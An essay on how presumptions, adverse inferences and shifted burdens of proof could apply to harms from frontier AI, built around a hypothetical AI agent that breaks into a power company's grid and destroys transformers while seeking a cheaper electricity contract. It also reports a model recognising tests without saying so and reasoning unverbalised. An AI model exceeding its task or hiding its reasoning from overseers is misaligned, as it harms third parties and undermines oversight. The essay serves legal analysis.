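# Presumptions, adverse inferences and shifted burdens of proof in frontier AI governance

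## What presumptions, adverse inferences and shifted burdens do

Presumptions, adverse inferences and shifted burdens of proof are legal devices for disputes in which one side holds most of the evidence. A presumption is a rule that once a party proves one fact, the court takes a second fact as true, usually until the other side shows otherwise. An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against a party because it withheld, lost or destroyed evidence. Burden shifting moves the duty to prove a point from the claimant, who brings the case, to the defendant. Courts have applied these devices to questions ranging from whether a letter arrived to who pays for coal miners' lung disease.

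Presumptions, adverse inferences and shifted burdens matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because the company that trains a model (the developer) also controls its records. The developer chooses which version runs, stores the logs, carries out the safety tests and decides when to release the model, while a person or business harmed by the model usually sees only the harm.

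### A break-in at a power company

Suppose a business asks an AI agent to find it a cheaper electricity contract. The agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing its own commands to other software, runs on a frontier model. Overnight it breaks into a power company's systems, changes settings on the grid equipment and burns out a row of transformers, causing $200 million in damage. The power company has network logs showing where the connections came from and what commands arrived. The model's developer holds the rest of the evidence: the exact model version, the agent's own record of what it did, the test results and the internal messages about safety. The business that set the agent to work (the deployer) kept no records.

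In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a similar case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it. They think the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

The obvious claim is negligence, which has four elements. The developer must have owed the power company a duty of care, which is a question for the judge. It must have breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer would have been. The breach must have caused the harm, and the test in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, is whether the carelessness was "a substantial factor" in it. Finally, the power company must have suffered damage. Its burnt transformers also matter to the question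 of duty, because California's courts recognise no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss. A factory that lost a day's sales in the blackout, with nothing of its own broken, would probably fail to show that the developer owed it a duty.

A claim for a defective product is about the product instead of the AI company's conduct, so the power company would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage. How much this helps the power company depends on the state. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, despite its reputation for being strict, as a mixture that includes some tests much like negligence. When they wrote, it was also unclear whether software counts as a product. Most courts that had considered the question had decided that it doesn't, unless it is part of a physical object.

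Under either claim, the power company has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Standard Closing Jury Instructions Civil March 2024* (2024) describe this standard to jurors as "more probably true than not true", which means that any probability above 50% is enough. The network logs are strong evidence of damage and may prove that an agent caused it, but they contain almost no evidence about whether the developer was careless.

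The law's usual remedy is disclosure before trial, called discovery in the United States, which lets each side demand relevant documents and data from the other. But Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a circle in which a claimant cannot justify a request for access without the information it is requesting. They counted 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. These disputes concerned forensic evidence, so the figure is a poor guide to how a power company with good lawyers and 200 million dollars at stake would fare. Even a generous disclosure order cannot bring back a model version that the developer has already replaced and deleted.

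### Producing evidence and persuading the court

"Burden of proof" refers loosely to two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court on that point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The judge decides whether the burden of production has been met. If a power company has to prove carelessness but offers nothing from which a reasonable jury could find it, the judge ends the case without the jury having to decide whom it believes. The burden of persuasion matters only once there is enough evidence on both sides to argue about.

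Judges do sometimes find the evidence evenly balanced. Justice O'Connor's opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) dealt with Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. The hearing judge found the two sides' evidence equally strong on whether he had the disease and whether it disabled him. She awarded the benefits because the Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won a tie. The Supreme Court held the rule unlawful, by six votes to three, because the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the order. Brown (1995), in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries*, explains that miners had needed to show only that they were as likely as not to be entitled to benefits, while the ordinary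 standard is more likely than not. Brown agreed with the Court's reading of the statute but urged Congress to revive the rule.

A school dispute illustrates this even more clearly. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005), the parents of a disabled boy in Maryland had challenged the school district's education plan for him. The hearing judge called the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", an exact tie, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were the side asking for relief.

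The Schaffer hearing suggests that shifting the burden of persuasion affects more than ties, which O'Connor remarked in the same opinion are very rare. If it affected only ties, it would hardly be worth legislating. A judge who finds a case "close" has some room to decide how close, and the burden determines which side the doubt counts against. The burden can also matter when the decisive record no longer exists. If nobody can now establish how the model's safeguards worked on the night of the break-in, the side with the burden may lose without the court weighing much evidence.

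The Schaffer parents made one argument that bears directly on AI, which was that fairness should keep a court from making a party prove "facts peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". O'Connor accepted this principle but gave it limited reach. She pointed out that parents had a statutory right to see the school's records and to have their child independently evaluated, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's evaluation. The power company's claim comes with no comparable rights, so its case for shifting the burden is stronger than the parents' was. But the lack of such rights also suggests a different remedy, giving claimants better access to evidence and leaving the burden of proof where it is.

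### From an inference to a rule that nobody can rebut

Suppose the power company has proved everything except that the developer carelessly released the model with a faulty safeguard, which was meant to stop an agent from breaking into other people's networks. Presumptions, adverse inferences and shifted burdens differ in how firmly they bind the court on that fact.

An inference binds it least. Under the California Evidence Code (2009), an inference is a deduction that someone may "logically and reasonably" draw from facts already established. The jury is free to decline. An adverse inference is an inference of this kind with missing evidence as its starting point. In NCLC's *Sample Jury Instruction Regarding Missing Evidence* (2019), which the National Consumer Law Center adapted from the Illinois pattern, jurors may infer that the missing item would have hurt the party that failed to produce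 it. The conditions include that the party controlled the item and could have produced it with reasonable diligence. So if the developer offers an engineer's recollection of the safeguard tests but no test records, the jury may suspect that the records are bad. It need not. (Courts can also punish a party for losing evidence, which is a separate power.)

A rebuttable presumption leaves the court less choice. Thompson (1976), in *Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota*, uses the standard example of a letter. If someone proves that she addressed, stamped and posted it, the law presumes delivery, and the court must treat the letter as delivered unless the addressee offers evidence to the contrary. For AI, a legislature might provide that once a claimant proves that an agent running on a developer's model broke into a computer system, the court presumes that the developer carelessly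 released the model with a faulty safeguard. That break-in is the trigger, the fact that brings the presumption into play, and the rebuttal is whatever the developer must show to defeat the presumption. The claimant still has to prove the trigger. A developer that says the agent ran on somebody else's model is disputing the trigger, and a presumption about safeguards doesn't help the claimant prove it.

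American lawyers have argued for more than a century about what happens to the presumption when the addressee swears that no letter came. On the view that James Bradley Thayer set out in 1898, the presumption shifts only the burden of production, so it disappears, like a bursting bubble in the usual image, once the addressee gives that testimony. On the opposing view, which lawyers associate with Edmund Morgan, the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the addressee has to convince the court that the letter never arrived.

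Opinion was evenly divided over the drafting of Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which governs presumptions in federal civil cases. According to Thompson, the advisory committee that drafted the rules chose Morgan's approach after thirteen years of study. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the presumption itself counted as evidence, so jurors would have had to weigh a rule of law against sworn testimony. The Senate wanted Thayer's approach, which prevailed in the rule that took effect in July 1975. Under that approach, a party needs little evidence to remove the presumption. The textbook section *Federal Rule 301* gives the test from the case law as evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that the presumed fact is untrue. The testimony of one credible engineer would probably meet that test.

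Morgan's side has the stronger argument about purpose. Lawmakers create a presumption for a reason, such as fairness or the difficulty of proof, and that reason still applies after the other side finds a witness. But Thayer's approach is easier to use in practice. Thompson thought the enacted rule the most workable because a judge can apply it without instructing the jury, whereas Morgan's version can require jurors to decide the fact that triggers the presumption with the burden on one party, and then the presumed fact with the burden on the other. For a claim against an AI developer, this practical objection seems weaker than the argument about purpose, because a developer will nearly always find a witness, and under Thayer's rule that is enough to remove the presumption.

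Lawmakers can choose the effect of each presumption separately. In California, a presumption that only helps to settle the case at hand shifts the burden of production, and one that carries out a wider public policy shifts the burden of persuasion. Thompson notes that the 1953 Uniform Rules of Evidence drew almost the same line but attached the opposite effects. The Indiana Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014) takes a middle course. The burden of persuasion does not shift, but the presumption keeps a "continuing effect" after contrary evidence comes in. If a legislature writes a presumption for AI harms without specifying its effect, the local default will apply. In a federal statute, that default is essentially Thayer's bubble.

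A rule can also shift a burden without being called a presumption. In the dismissal cases that O'Connor discussed in the Ondecko judgment, a worker first had to persuade the National Labor Relations Board that hostility to unions had contributed to the sacking. The employer then had to persuade the Board that it would have sacked the worker anyway. On that one issue, the rule has the same effect as a Morgan presumption.

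The strongest kind of presumption is the conclusive presumption, which no evidence can rebut. The black lung legislation contains both rebuttable and conclusive presumptions, as the U.S. Supreme Court had explained in a benefits case before Ondecko's. If a miner had the disease and had worked ten years in the mines, the law presumed that the work had caused it, but the mine operator could try to prove otherwise. If a miner had medical evidence of the complicated form, the law presumed total disability, and the operator could not rebut this. The textbook summary *Key Points* classes conclusive presumptions as "actually substantive rules of law". In the power-company example, if the law conclusively presumed a careless release after every break-in, carelessness would no longer be part of the claim. That would be close to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it caused whether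 or not it was careless.

### The same evidence under each rule

Suppose the jury finds the two sides' evidence on the safeguard equally convincing. The power company's expert has studied the network logs and concludes that a working safeguard would have blocked those commands. The developer's engineer testifies that the safeguard passed its tests and that the deployer's unusual instructions got around it.

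| Rule that applies | If the developer offers no evidence | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| No device | The power company must still persuade the jury | The power company loses |
| Adverse inference from missing test records | The jury may find against the developer | The power company wins if the jury draws the inference, and otherwise loses |
| Presumption on Thayer's view | The power company wins the point | The power company loses |
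| Presumption on Morgan's view | The power company wins the point | The power company wins |
| Conclusive presumption | The power company wins the point | The power company wins, as it would against any evidence |

In the table, an adverse inference is weaker than a Thayer presumption in the sense that it compels nothing, yet it can decide a tied case and the presumption cannot. The presumption has dropped out by then, but the jury can still hold the missing test records against the developer. California's code expressly allows the court to draw any inference that the facts support after a Thayer presumption drops out. An advocate with a Thayer presumption should therefore want the adverse inference as well.

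### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should missing test records move a court? Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a way to think about it. It is simplest in odds. If a claim has a 25 per cent chance of being true, there is one chance for it to every three against, so the odds are 1 to 3, or 1/3. The rule is:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

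Suppose the rest of the evidence puts the odds of a faulty safeguard at 1/3, a probability of 25 per cent, and the developer cannot produce its test records. Suppose also that a developer with a faulty safeguard would lack its records 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because somebody had a motive to lose them, and that a developer with a sound one would lack them 15 per cent of the time. (These numbers are made up.) The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the posterior odds are 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, a probability of 4/7, or about 57 per cent. With the missing records taken into account, the power company meets the "more likely than not" standard.

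The answer depends heavily on the 15 per cent. If developers with sound safeguards also lose their records 30 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 2, the posterior odds to 2/3 and the probability to 40 per cent. If every developer deletes its test records after a month, the ratio is 1 and their absence does not change the odds. A further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its ratio has to allow for what the court already knows. If one failed disk caused two gaps in the records, the court should not count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

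Bayes' rule helps distinguish these devices, although courts do not ask jurors to do this arithmetic and reasonable people can start from different prior odds. "More likely than not" means odds above 1. An adverse inference changes the odds, and its strength depends on its likelihood ratio. A Morgan presumption can leave the odds unchanged but change who wins when they are exactly 1.

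## Finding which facts outsiders cannot prove

Before choosing between a presumption, an adverse inference and a shifted burden of proof, a lawyer or legislator has to find out what the claimant can't prove, and why. The developer may have a test record and refuse to hand it over, or it may never have run the test. In both cases the claimant has no record to show the jury, but a disclosure order will help only if a record exists.

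### How requests for evidence fail

Cen and colleagues, who counted the TrueAllele disputes, also examined thirteen lawsuits or groups of lawsuits in detail. They looked for claims against companies and public bodies that build or use AI, on grounds ranging from copyright to job discrimination and due process. Few AI cases have reached a final judgment, so they added older disputes about automated decisions. They started with cases they already knew, a casebook and news reports, then traced both the sources these cited and the sources that cited them. They also used AI research tools, because many rulings on access are minor orders that are hard to find in court dockets.

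This sample is not random, so it can show how requests fail but not how often. It also contains nothing like the grid break-in; the closest case is probably *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother's claim over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, which had not yet reached discovery.

Some companies object that the evidence would not help. UnitedHealth, an insurer whose patients say that its software cut off their care, replied that the software was only a guide for doctors. It asked the judge to limit discovery at first to that question and to the patients named in the suit, and the judge refused. Other companies argue that a general description of the system is enough, or that their own studies have already shown that it works. A New Jersey court rejected both arguments in one of the TrueAllele cases, *State v. Pickett*. The program's maker or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation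 studies, and the version used in the case was newer than all of them. A frontier developer's published safety tests will have the same weakness if the developer updated the model after running them.

The remaining objections are that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, compromise users' privacy, or make the company spend too much on finding and copying the material. Sometimes a company offers access on unworkable terms. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's maker offered to let the defence read its code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, if the reader took notes by hand and accepted automatic liability of $1 million. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible. Courts don't always accept objections about expense. When Michigan officials estimated that producing records of an automated fraud detector could cost more than $1 million, the judge ordered production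 anyway.

TrueAllele is also the clearest example of a party needing evidence to justify asking for evidence. A California appeal court cancelled one order for the source code because the defence had not shown specifically enough why it needed the code, though it is hard to identify specific errors in a program without seeing it. Across the 24 TrueAllele disputes, the legal standard seems to have made little difference. Twelve of the thirteen courts applying the Frye standard, which turns on whether scientists generally accept a method, refused to order disclosure. Three of the four courts applying the Daubert standard also refused, even though it looks more favourable to the defence because judges also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs.

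The three successful requests were among the more recent. In each, the defence argued that independent reviewers had found errors in comparable software that other checks had missed. The power company could try the same argument, and its lawyers could start with the intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

Cen and colleagues trace these failures to seven things that developers usually have and claimants usually lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. Lawyers argue mostly about the model and the data. Expertise, computing power and infrastructure get less attention, although a company that received a frontier model's files could do very little with them if it lacked these three.

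One kind of access can sometimes replace another, but only if it provides evidence on the same question. Good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests may make up for limited access to the model itself. In a discrimination case, Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, agreed to hand over training data but withheld records of how real applicants had fared. The training data would not show whom the software had rejected.

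### A test for granting access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that judges could apply under the existing rules of discovery. The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove its case, or if it couldn't do so even with everything the developer has. The power company would probably pass, because its network logs contain almost no evidence about whether the developer was careless, while the developer's safety tests and internal messages might contain a great deal.

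The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would allow the claimant to reproduce the elements of its claim. For a publisher suing over copied articles, Cen and colleagues suggest that the baseline is being able to query the models. For the power company, it might be supervised runs of the old model version, with the same task and a replica of the grid network. The request passes if:

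*benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline*

The benefit is what the access is worth to the claimant. The risk is what the developer could lose by granting it, weighted by how likely the loss is.

Suppose the supervised runs are worth $4 million to the power company and carry an expected loss of $500,000 for the developer, which gives a baseline ratio of 8. The safety test records are worth $6 million and carry an expected loss of $600,000. Their ratio of 10 is above the baseline, so the request passes. The power company also asks for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. They are worth $10 million to the company, but a 1 per cent chance of a leak costing $5 billion is an expected loss of $50 million. The ratio is 0.2, so the request fails.

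In the last part of the test, the developer may propose an alternative, such as having a neutral expert read the test records in a secure room. The alternative must be as useful for what the claimant wants to prove, and its ratio of benefit to risk can't be worse. Cen and colleagues would also let a developer accept an adverse inference instead of disclosing, which could suit a developer whose test records explain how to attack a power grid.

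The test is useful as a list of questions, but I would not expect two judges to get the same numbers out of it.

 

Cen and colleagues accept any consistent unit of measurement, monetary or not. They describe the benefit of access as what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access by itself. On that measure, a frontier model's weights are worth the cost of training the model, however little they reveal about carelessness, yet Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail. Internal messages have no price on that measure because nobody can recreate them.

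The ratio can also produce odd results. If the developer builds a safer facility for the supervised runs and halves the runs' expected loss to $250,000, the baseline ratio rises to 16. The request for test records, which has a ratio of 10, now fails, although nothing about the records has changed. The baseline also suits copyright and discrimination cases better than negligence cases. A claimant who gets a model to copy an article again has reproduced most of the wrong, but a power company that gets an agent to break in again has shown only that the agent can break in. Whether the developer was careless depends on what its staff knew and did, so a judge in a negligence case should probably count the safety records as part of the baseline.

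The start of the test poses a further difficulty, because the judge has to predict what the developer's files would prove before any outsider has read them. Sampling would help. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case in which the emails sought were on old backup tapes, the court used a sample to estimate how useful the rest would be before ordering a large-scale restoration. A judge could sample a month of agent logs in the same way.

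### Four kinds of proof gap

Better access solves only some of the power company's problems. Its proof gaps are the elements it can't prove with the evidence it can get, and they fall into four kinds: withheld, missing, untested and unknown.

Evidence is withheld when the developer has it and does not hand it over. An outsider who persists may still obtain it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about training data, Meta's representative testified that the company had been unable to find evidence of what its staff had downloaded from a pirate library. Logs of the downloads turned up in April 2025. The plaintiffs learned of two internal databases only because a document they had received contained a link.

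Evidence can be missing because the developer lost it, deleted it or never recorded it. Canadian immigration officials deleted the spreadsheets behind their visa decisions every day, and *The New York Times* found that OpenAI had not been preserving chat logs the newspaper wanted for its copyright claim. In Idaho, a court gave disabled people almost complete access to the formula that had cut their care budgets, but the state had never tested the formula's accuracy, so it had no test results to disclose. Developers therefore have an incentive to test less, since doing so leaves them with less to disclose.

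An outsider may be unable to tell missing evidence from withheld evidence. Workday told a court that it had no evaluation data for its screening tool because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, even though the company's own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. To find out whether the evidence is missing or withheld, a claimant in that position may need sworn testimony about what records existed, who kept them and when they disappeared.

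An untested fact is one that can be established only by creating new evidence with the developer's computing power and expertise. Teachers in Houston faced this problem when they challenged the software that scored their work. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the others. In Michigan, a state auditor reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings, which no single claimant could have done, and discovered that 93 per cent involved no fraud.

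The power company's missing experiment is a rerun of the break-in. If the old model version still exists, the court could have somebody run the agent 1,000 times with the safeguard as released and 1,000 times with a working one. If the agent breaks in 40 times with the released safeguard and 4 times with the working one, a working safeguard would have prevented about nine break-ins in ten. (These numbers are also invented, and the estimate assumes that the working safeguard causes no break-ins of its own.) That would be good evidence of causation, and nobody would have to explain what happened inside the model. But the test would take thousands of runs on the developer's equipment, and the two sides would argue about whether the replica was realistic. For some catastrophic harms, such as the release of a pathogen, a full rerun would be out of the question.

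An unknown fact is one that nobody can establish, including the developer. For example, a developer may have every log and still be unable to explain why an agent looking for a cheaper tariff started changing the settings on grid equipment.

The table shows which gap the power company will usually meet on each point.

| What the power company must prove | Evidence that would help | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
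| The agent ran on this developer's model | Account records and server logs | Withheld, or missing if the developer deleted the logs |
| Duty of care | Warnings the developer had about such break-ins | Often none, since the judge decides the question, but the warnings may be withheld |
| Breach of that duty | Safety tests, release decisions and internal messages | Withheld, or missing if nobody ran or recorded the tests |
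| A defect, in a product claim | Trials of the released model against a safer design | Untested |
| Causation | Reruns with and without a working safeguard | Untested, or unknown if the claim depends on why the model acted |
| Damage | Repair bills and the power company's own logs | None |

Each gap needs a different remedy, and unknown facts are harder to address than the others. An access order is the natural remedy for withheld evidence. Missing evidence may justify an adverse inference, and a duty to keep records would prevent some of the losses. If a fact is untested, a court could order the developer to run experiments designed by the claimant's expert, or to pay someone else to run them.

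### When the developer does not know either

Engineers design the process that trains a frontier model, but the model learns its abilities from data, usually without anyone understanding the mechanisms that result. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) worked through hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed the best case for the victim, in which the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents, training data and logs, but still expected an expert to have considerable difficulty proving fault, defect or causation. They wrote that even a system's creators may find it impossible to understand how its code, data and learned parameters combine to form a decision.

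Researchers have learned a lot since 2022 about how models work internally, but the largest research efforts have become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the internal mechanisms of the company's Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months, partly because investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

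One common explanation of why networks are hard to understand is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If that is how networks work, nobody can tell what a neuron does just by inspecting it, and researchers have to train a second model to separate the concepts in the first.

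Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that design problems and weak tools had made that image model look tangled. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In a friendly reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret, although some of the work probably carries over.

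Even if Cammarata is right, understanding most of a model's neurons falls short of explaining a single decision. But somebody with enough computing power and access could then look for the reason for the break-in, so a statute that treats AI as permanently inexplicable could soon be out of date.

Partial explanations of a model's behaviour already exist. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in writing, and a further model to rebuild the activity from that description. The pair scores better when the rebuilt activity is closer to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. However, the training doesn't directly reward faithful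 descriptions, and the researchers checked their findings by other methods. In court, such descriptions would be better as leads for further testing than as proof of why an agent acted.

Explanations that merely sound right are particularly dangerous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation that would appear whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should hardly change the court's view. A lawyer facing an explanation from one of these methods should ask whether the expert tried the same method on a randomised network, and what it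 found.

The agent's own record may also become less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it afterwards. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Even if the developer preserved the full log, it might not contain the reason for the break-in.

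A party cannot disclose what it does not know, and this limits most of the available devices. If the power company has to prove why the model acted, full access will not help, and a judge applying the test from Cen and colleagues should refuse the request at the outset because even the developer's files could not prove the point. An adverse inference would have little basis, since developers of safe and unsafe models would be equally unable to explain why their models acted as they did. A Thayer presumption helps only until the developer offers enough evidence to put the point in dispute, after which the power company must prove it without the presumption. Only a rule that moves the burden of persuasion, or removes the element from the claim, changes who loses when nobody knows why the model acted.

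It is arguably fair to put that cost on the developer, which chose to release a system it did not fully understand and is best placed to study it. The developer can reply that it may lose despite having taken every known precaution, which is close to strict liability. How often this dispute arises depends partly on how the legislature defines the claim. If the power company has to prove only that the safeguard failed and that a working one would probably have stopped the break-in, test records and reruns may be enough, even if no one can explain why the model behaved as it did.

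## Drawing conclusions from evidence that is withheld or lost

The classic example of an adverse inference is *Armory v. Delamirie*, a 1722 English case. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a London goldsmith for a valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the boy got back only the empty setting. He won his case, but nobody could price the stones because the court had never seen them. The Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should award the price of the best stones that would fit the setting.

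If the stones were poor, the goldsmith could easily have proved it by producing them, so it was reasonable to hold their absence against him. The size of the empty socket also limited the inference, because the jury could not assume stones too large to fit it. Similarly, if a developer's safeguard tests have disappeared, the jury in the power company's case may suspect that the safeguard failed the tests, but their absence is not evidence of what the transformers were worth or whether the agent ran on that developer's model.

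### From the duty to preserve to the sanction

In US federal courts, a party must preserve evidence once it knows that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. A company must then suspend its routine deletion, usually by sending staff an instruction called a litigation hold. If the company refuses the other side's request for documents or data, the judge can order it to produce them, and if it still does not, the other side can ask for a sanction.

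When a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to treat a disputed fact as established, stop that party from contesting it, exclude the party's evidence or even decide the case against it. The rule does not require an intention to hide anything, although judges usually reserve the harshest measures for wilful disobedience. Rule 37(b) could help the power company more than an adverse inference would, because if the judge treats it as established that the safeguard was faulty, the jury cannot find otherwise.

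Rule 37(e), which e-Discovery Team reproduces with the 2015 changes marked, governs lost electronic data. The court first considers whether the party should have kept the data for the litigation, whether it lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether anything can replace them. If a backup can replace the data, the rule provides no sanction for the loss. If nothing can replace them and the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". In at least fifty reported cases, judges have considered letting the jury hear about the loss and draw its own conclusions.

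The court can go further only if the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the data. It may then presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do the same, or end the case.

The intent requirement dates from December 2015. Before that, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), five federal appeal courts had accepted that negligence could justify an adverse inference at least sometimes. The best-known decision is *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), about a company that failed to produce emails from its backup tapes in time for trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York, reasoned that each side should bear the risk of its own negligence, since a missing email does the same damage to an opponent whether somebody destroyed it on purpose or by accident.

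The committee that drafted the 2015 rule rejected this reasoning because a careless loss does not suggest that the data were unfavorable. A company with favorable data is about as likely to lose them by accident as a company with unfavorable data, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. The committee seems right about the probability, but the Second Circuit was mostly concerned with which side should suffer for the loss. That argument is still relevant when one side keeps nearly all the records, though it supports shifting the burden of persuasion better than it supports drawing an inference.

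Accidental loss may also be a little more informative in a claim about AI safety than in most claims. A developer that loses its own safety tests has given some evidence that it runs its safety work carelessly, which is what the power company has to prove. Courts are wary of inferring one careless act from another, so this evidence is unlikely to win a case by itself.

The 2015 rule did not change the law on physical evidence. In a federal court that still follows the older approach, the power company could therefore face an adverse inference for carelessly scrapping its burnt transformers, while the developer could not face one for carelessly deleting the agent's logs. Courts have also applied the rule inconsistently, and *Amended Rule 37(e)* counted more than 60 early decisions that ignored it, often without explanation.

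### The missing Actos files

In 2002, ahead of legal action over its type 2 diabetes drug Actos, the Japanese company Takeda told staff to keep documents about the drug. When patients later sued over bladder cancer, Takeda could not produce files for 46 clinical and sales employees. Chemistry World's *Judge finds absence of Takeda documentation in bladder cancer case ‘disturbing’* reports that the files for 38 of them disappeared after the instruction.

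Terrence Allen's claim was the first to reach a jury out of more than 3,700 before Judge Rebecca Doherty in Louisiana. Folger Levin's *Spoliation and the $9 Billion Verdict* explains that she allowed jurors to draw an adverse inference and conclude that the missing documents would have shown that Takeda knew of the link between Actos and bladder cancer. In April 2014 the jury awarded $1.475 million in compensation and $9 billion in punitive damages, $6 billion against Takeda and $3 billion against Eli Lilly, which had helped to market the drug.

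In her written ruling in June, Doherty found that Takeda had deleted the files intentionally and in bad faith, so Allen could probably have obtained the same instruction under the 2015 rule. In October she cut the punitive damages to $36.8 million, ruling that an award of about 6,000 times the compensation was unconstitutionally excessive. Horvitz & Levy's *Judge cuts Actos punitive damages award from $9 billion to $36.8 million* (2014) reports that Takeda's share was $27.6 million and Lilly's was $9.2 million, and that compensation was reduced to $1.27 million. She refused a new trial. In April 2015 Takeda agreed to pay about $2.4 billion, without admitting liability, to settle most of the roughly 9,000 claims it then faced.

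It is hard to say how much of this was due to the missing files. Drug Discovery News' *Takeda, Eli Lilly found liable by jury in Actos claims* quotes a litigator who named the judge's instruction as one of two major factors in the verdict. But jurors also had evidence that officials at both companies knew of the cancer risk, according to Claims Journal (2014). Takeda also won some of the other Actos trials.

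The punitive damages matter because an adverse inference is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose the developer would certainly lose the power company's $200 million claim if it disclosed its records. If it destroys them and still has a 50 per cent chance of losing, because the court may find intent and the jury may draw the inference, its expected loss falls to $100 million. At worst, the inference makes the developer lose a case it would have lost by disclosing the records. Deterrence therefore requires a further penalty, such as punitive damages, fines or prosecution for destroying evidence. If a catastrophe has already bankrupted the developer, more damages would add no deterrence, leaving only the threat of penalties for individuals.

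### The ChatGPT logs

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs is the closest thing to a test of how courts would treat missing evidence about frontier AI. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles and sought the logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced them for users. In January 2024 it wrote to remind OpenAI to preserve its models' outputs. The *Times* and the other publishers suing OpenAI allege in their sanctions motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI went on to delete billions of ChatGPT conversations and that it destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

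On 13 May 2025, more than sixteen months into the lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". OpenAI objected that the order covered chats that users had chosen to delete, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright. This inference about users was a reason for keeping the logs, not a finding against OpenAI. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

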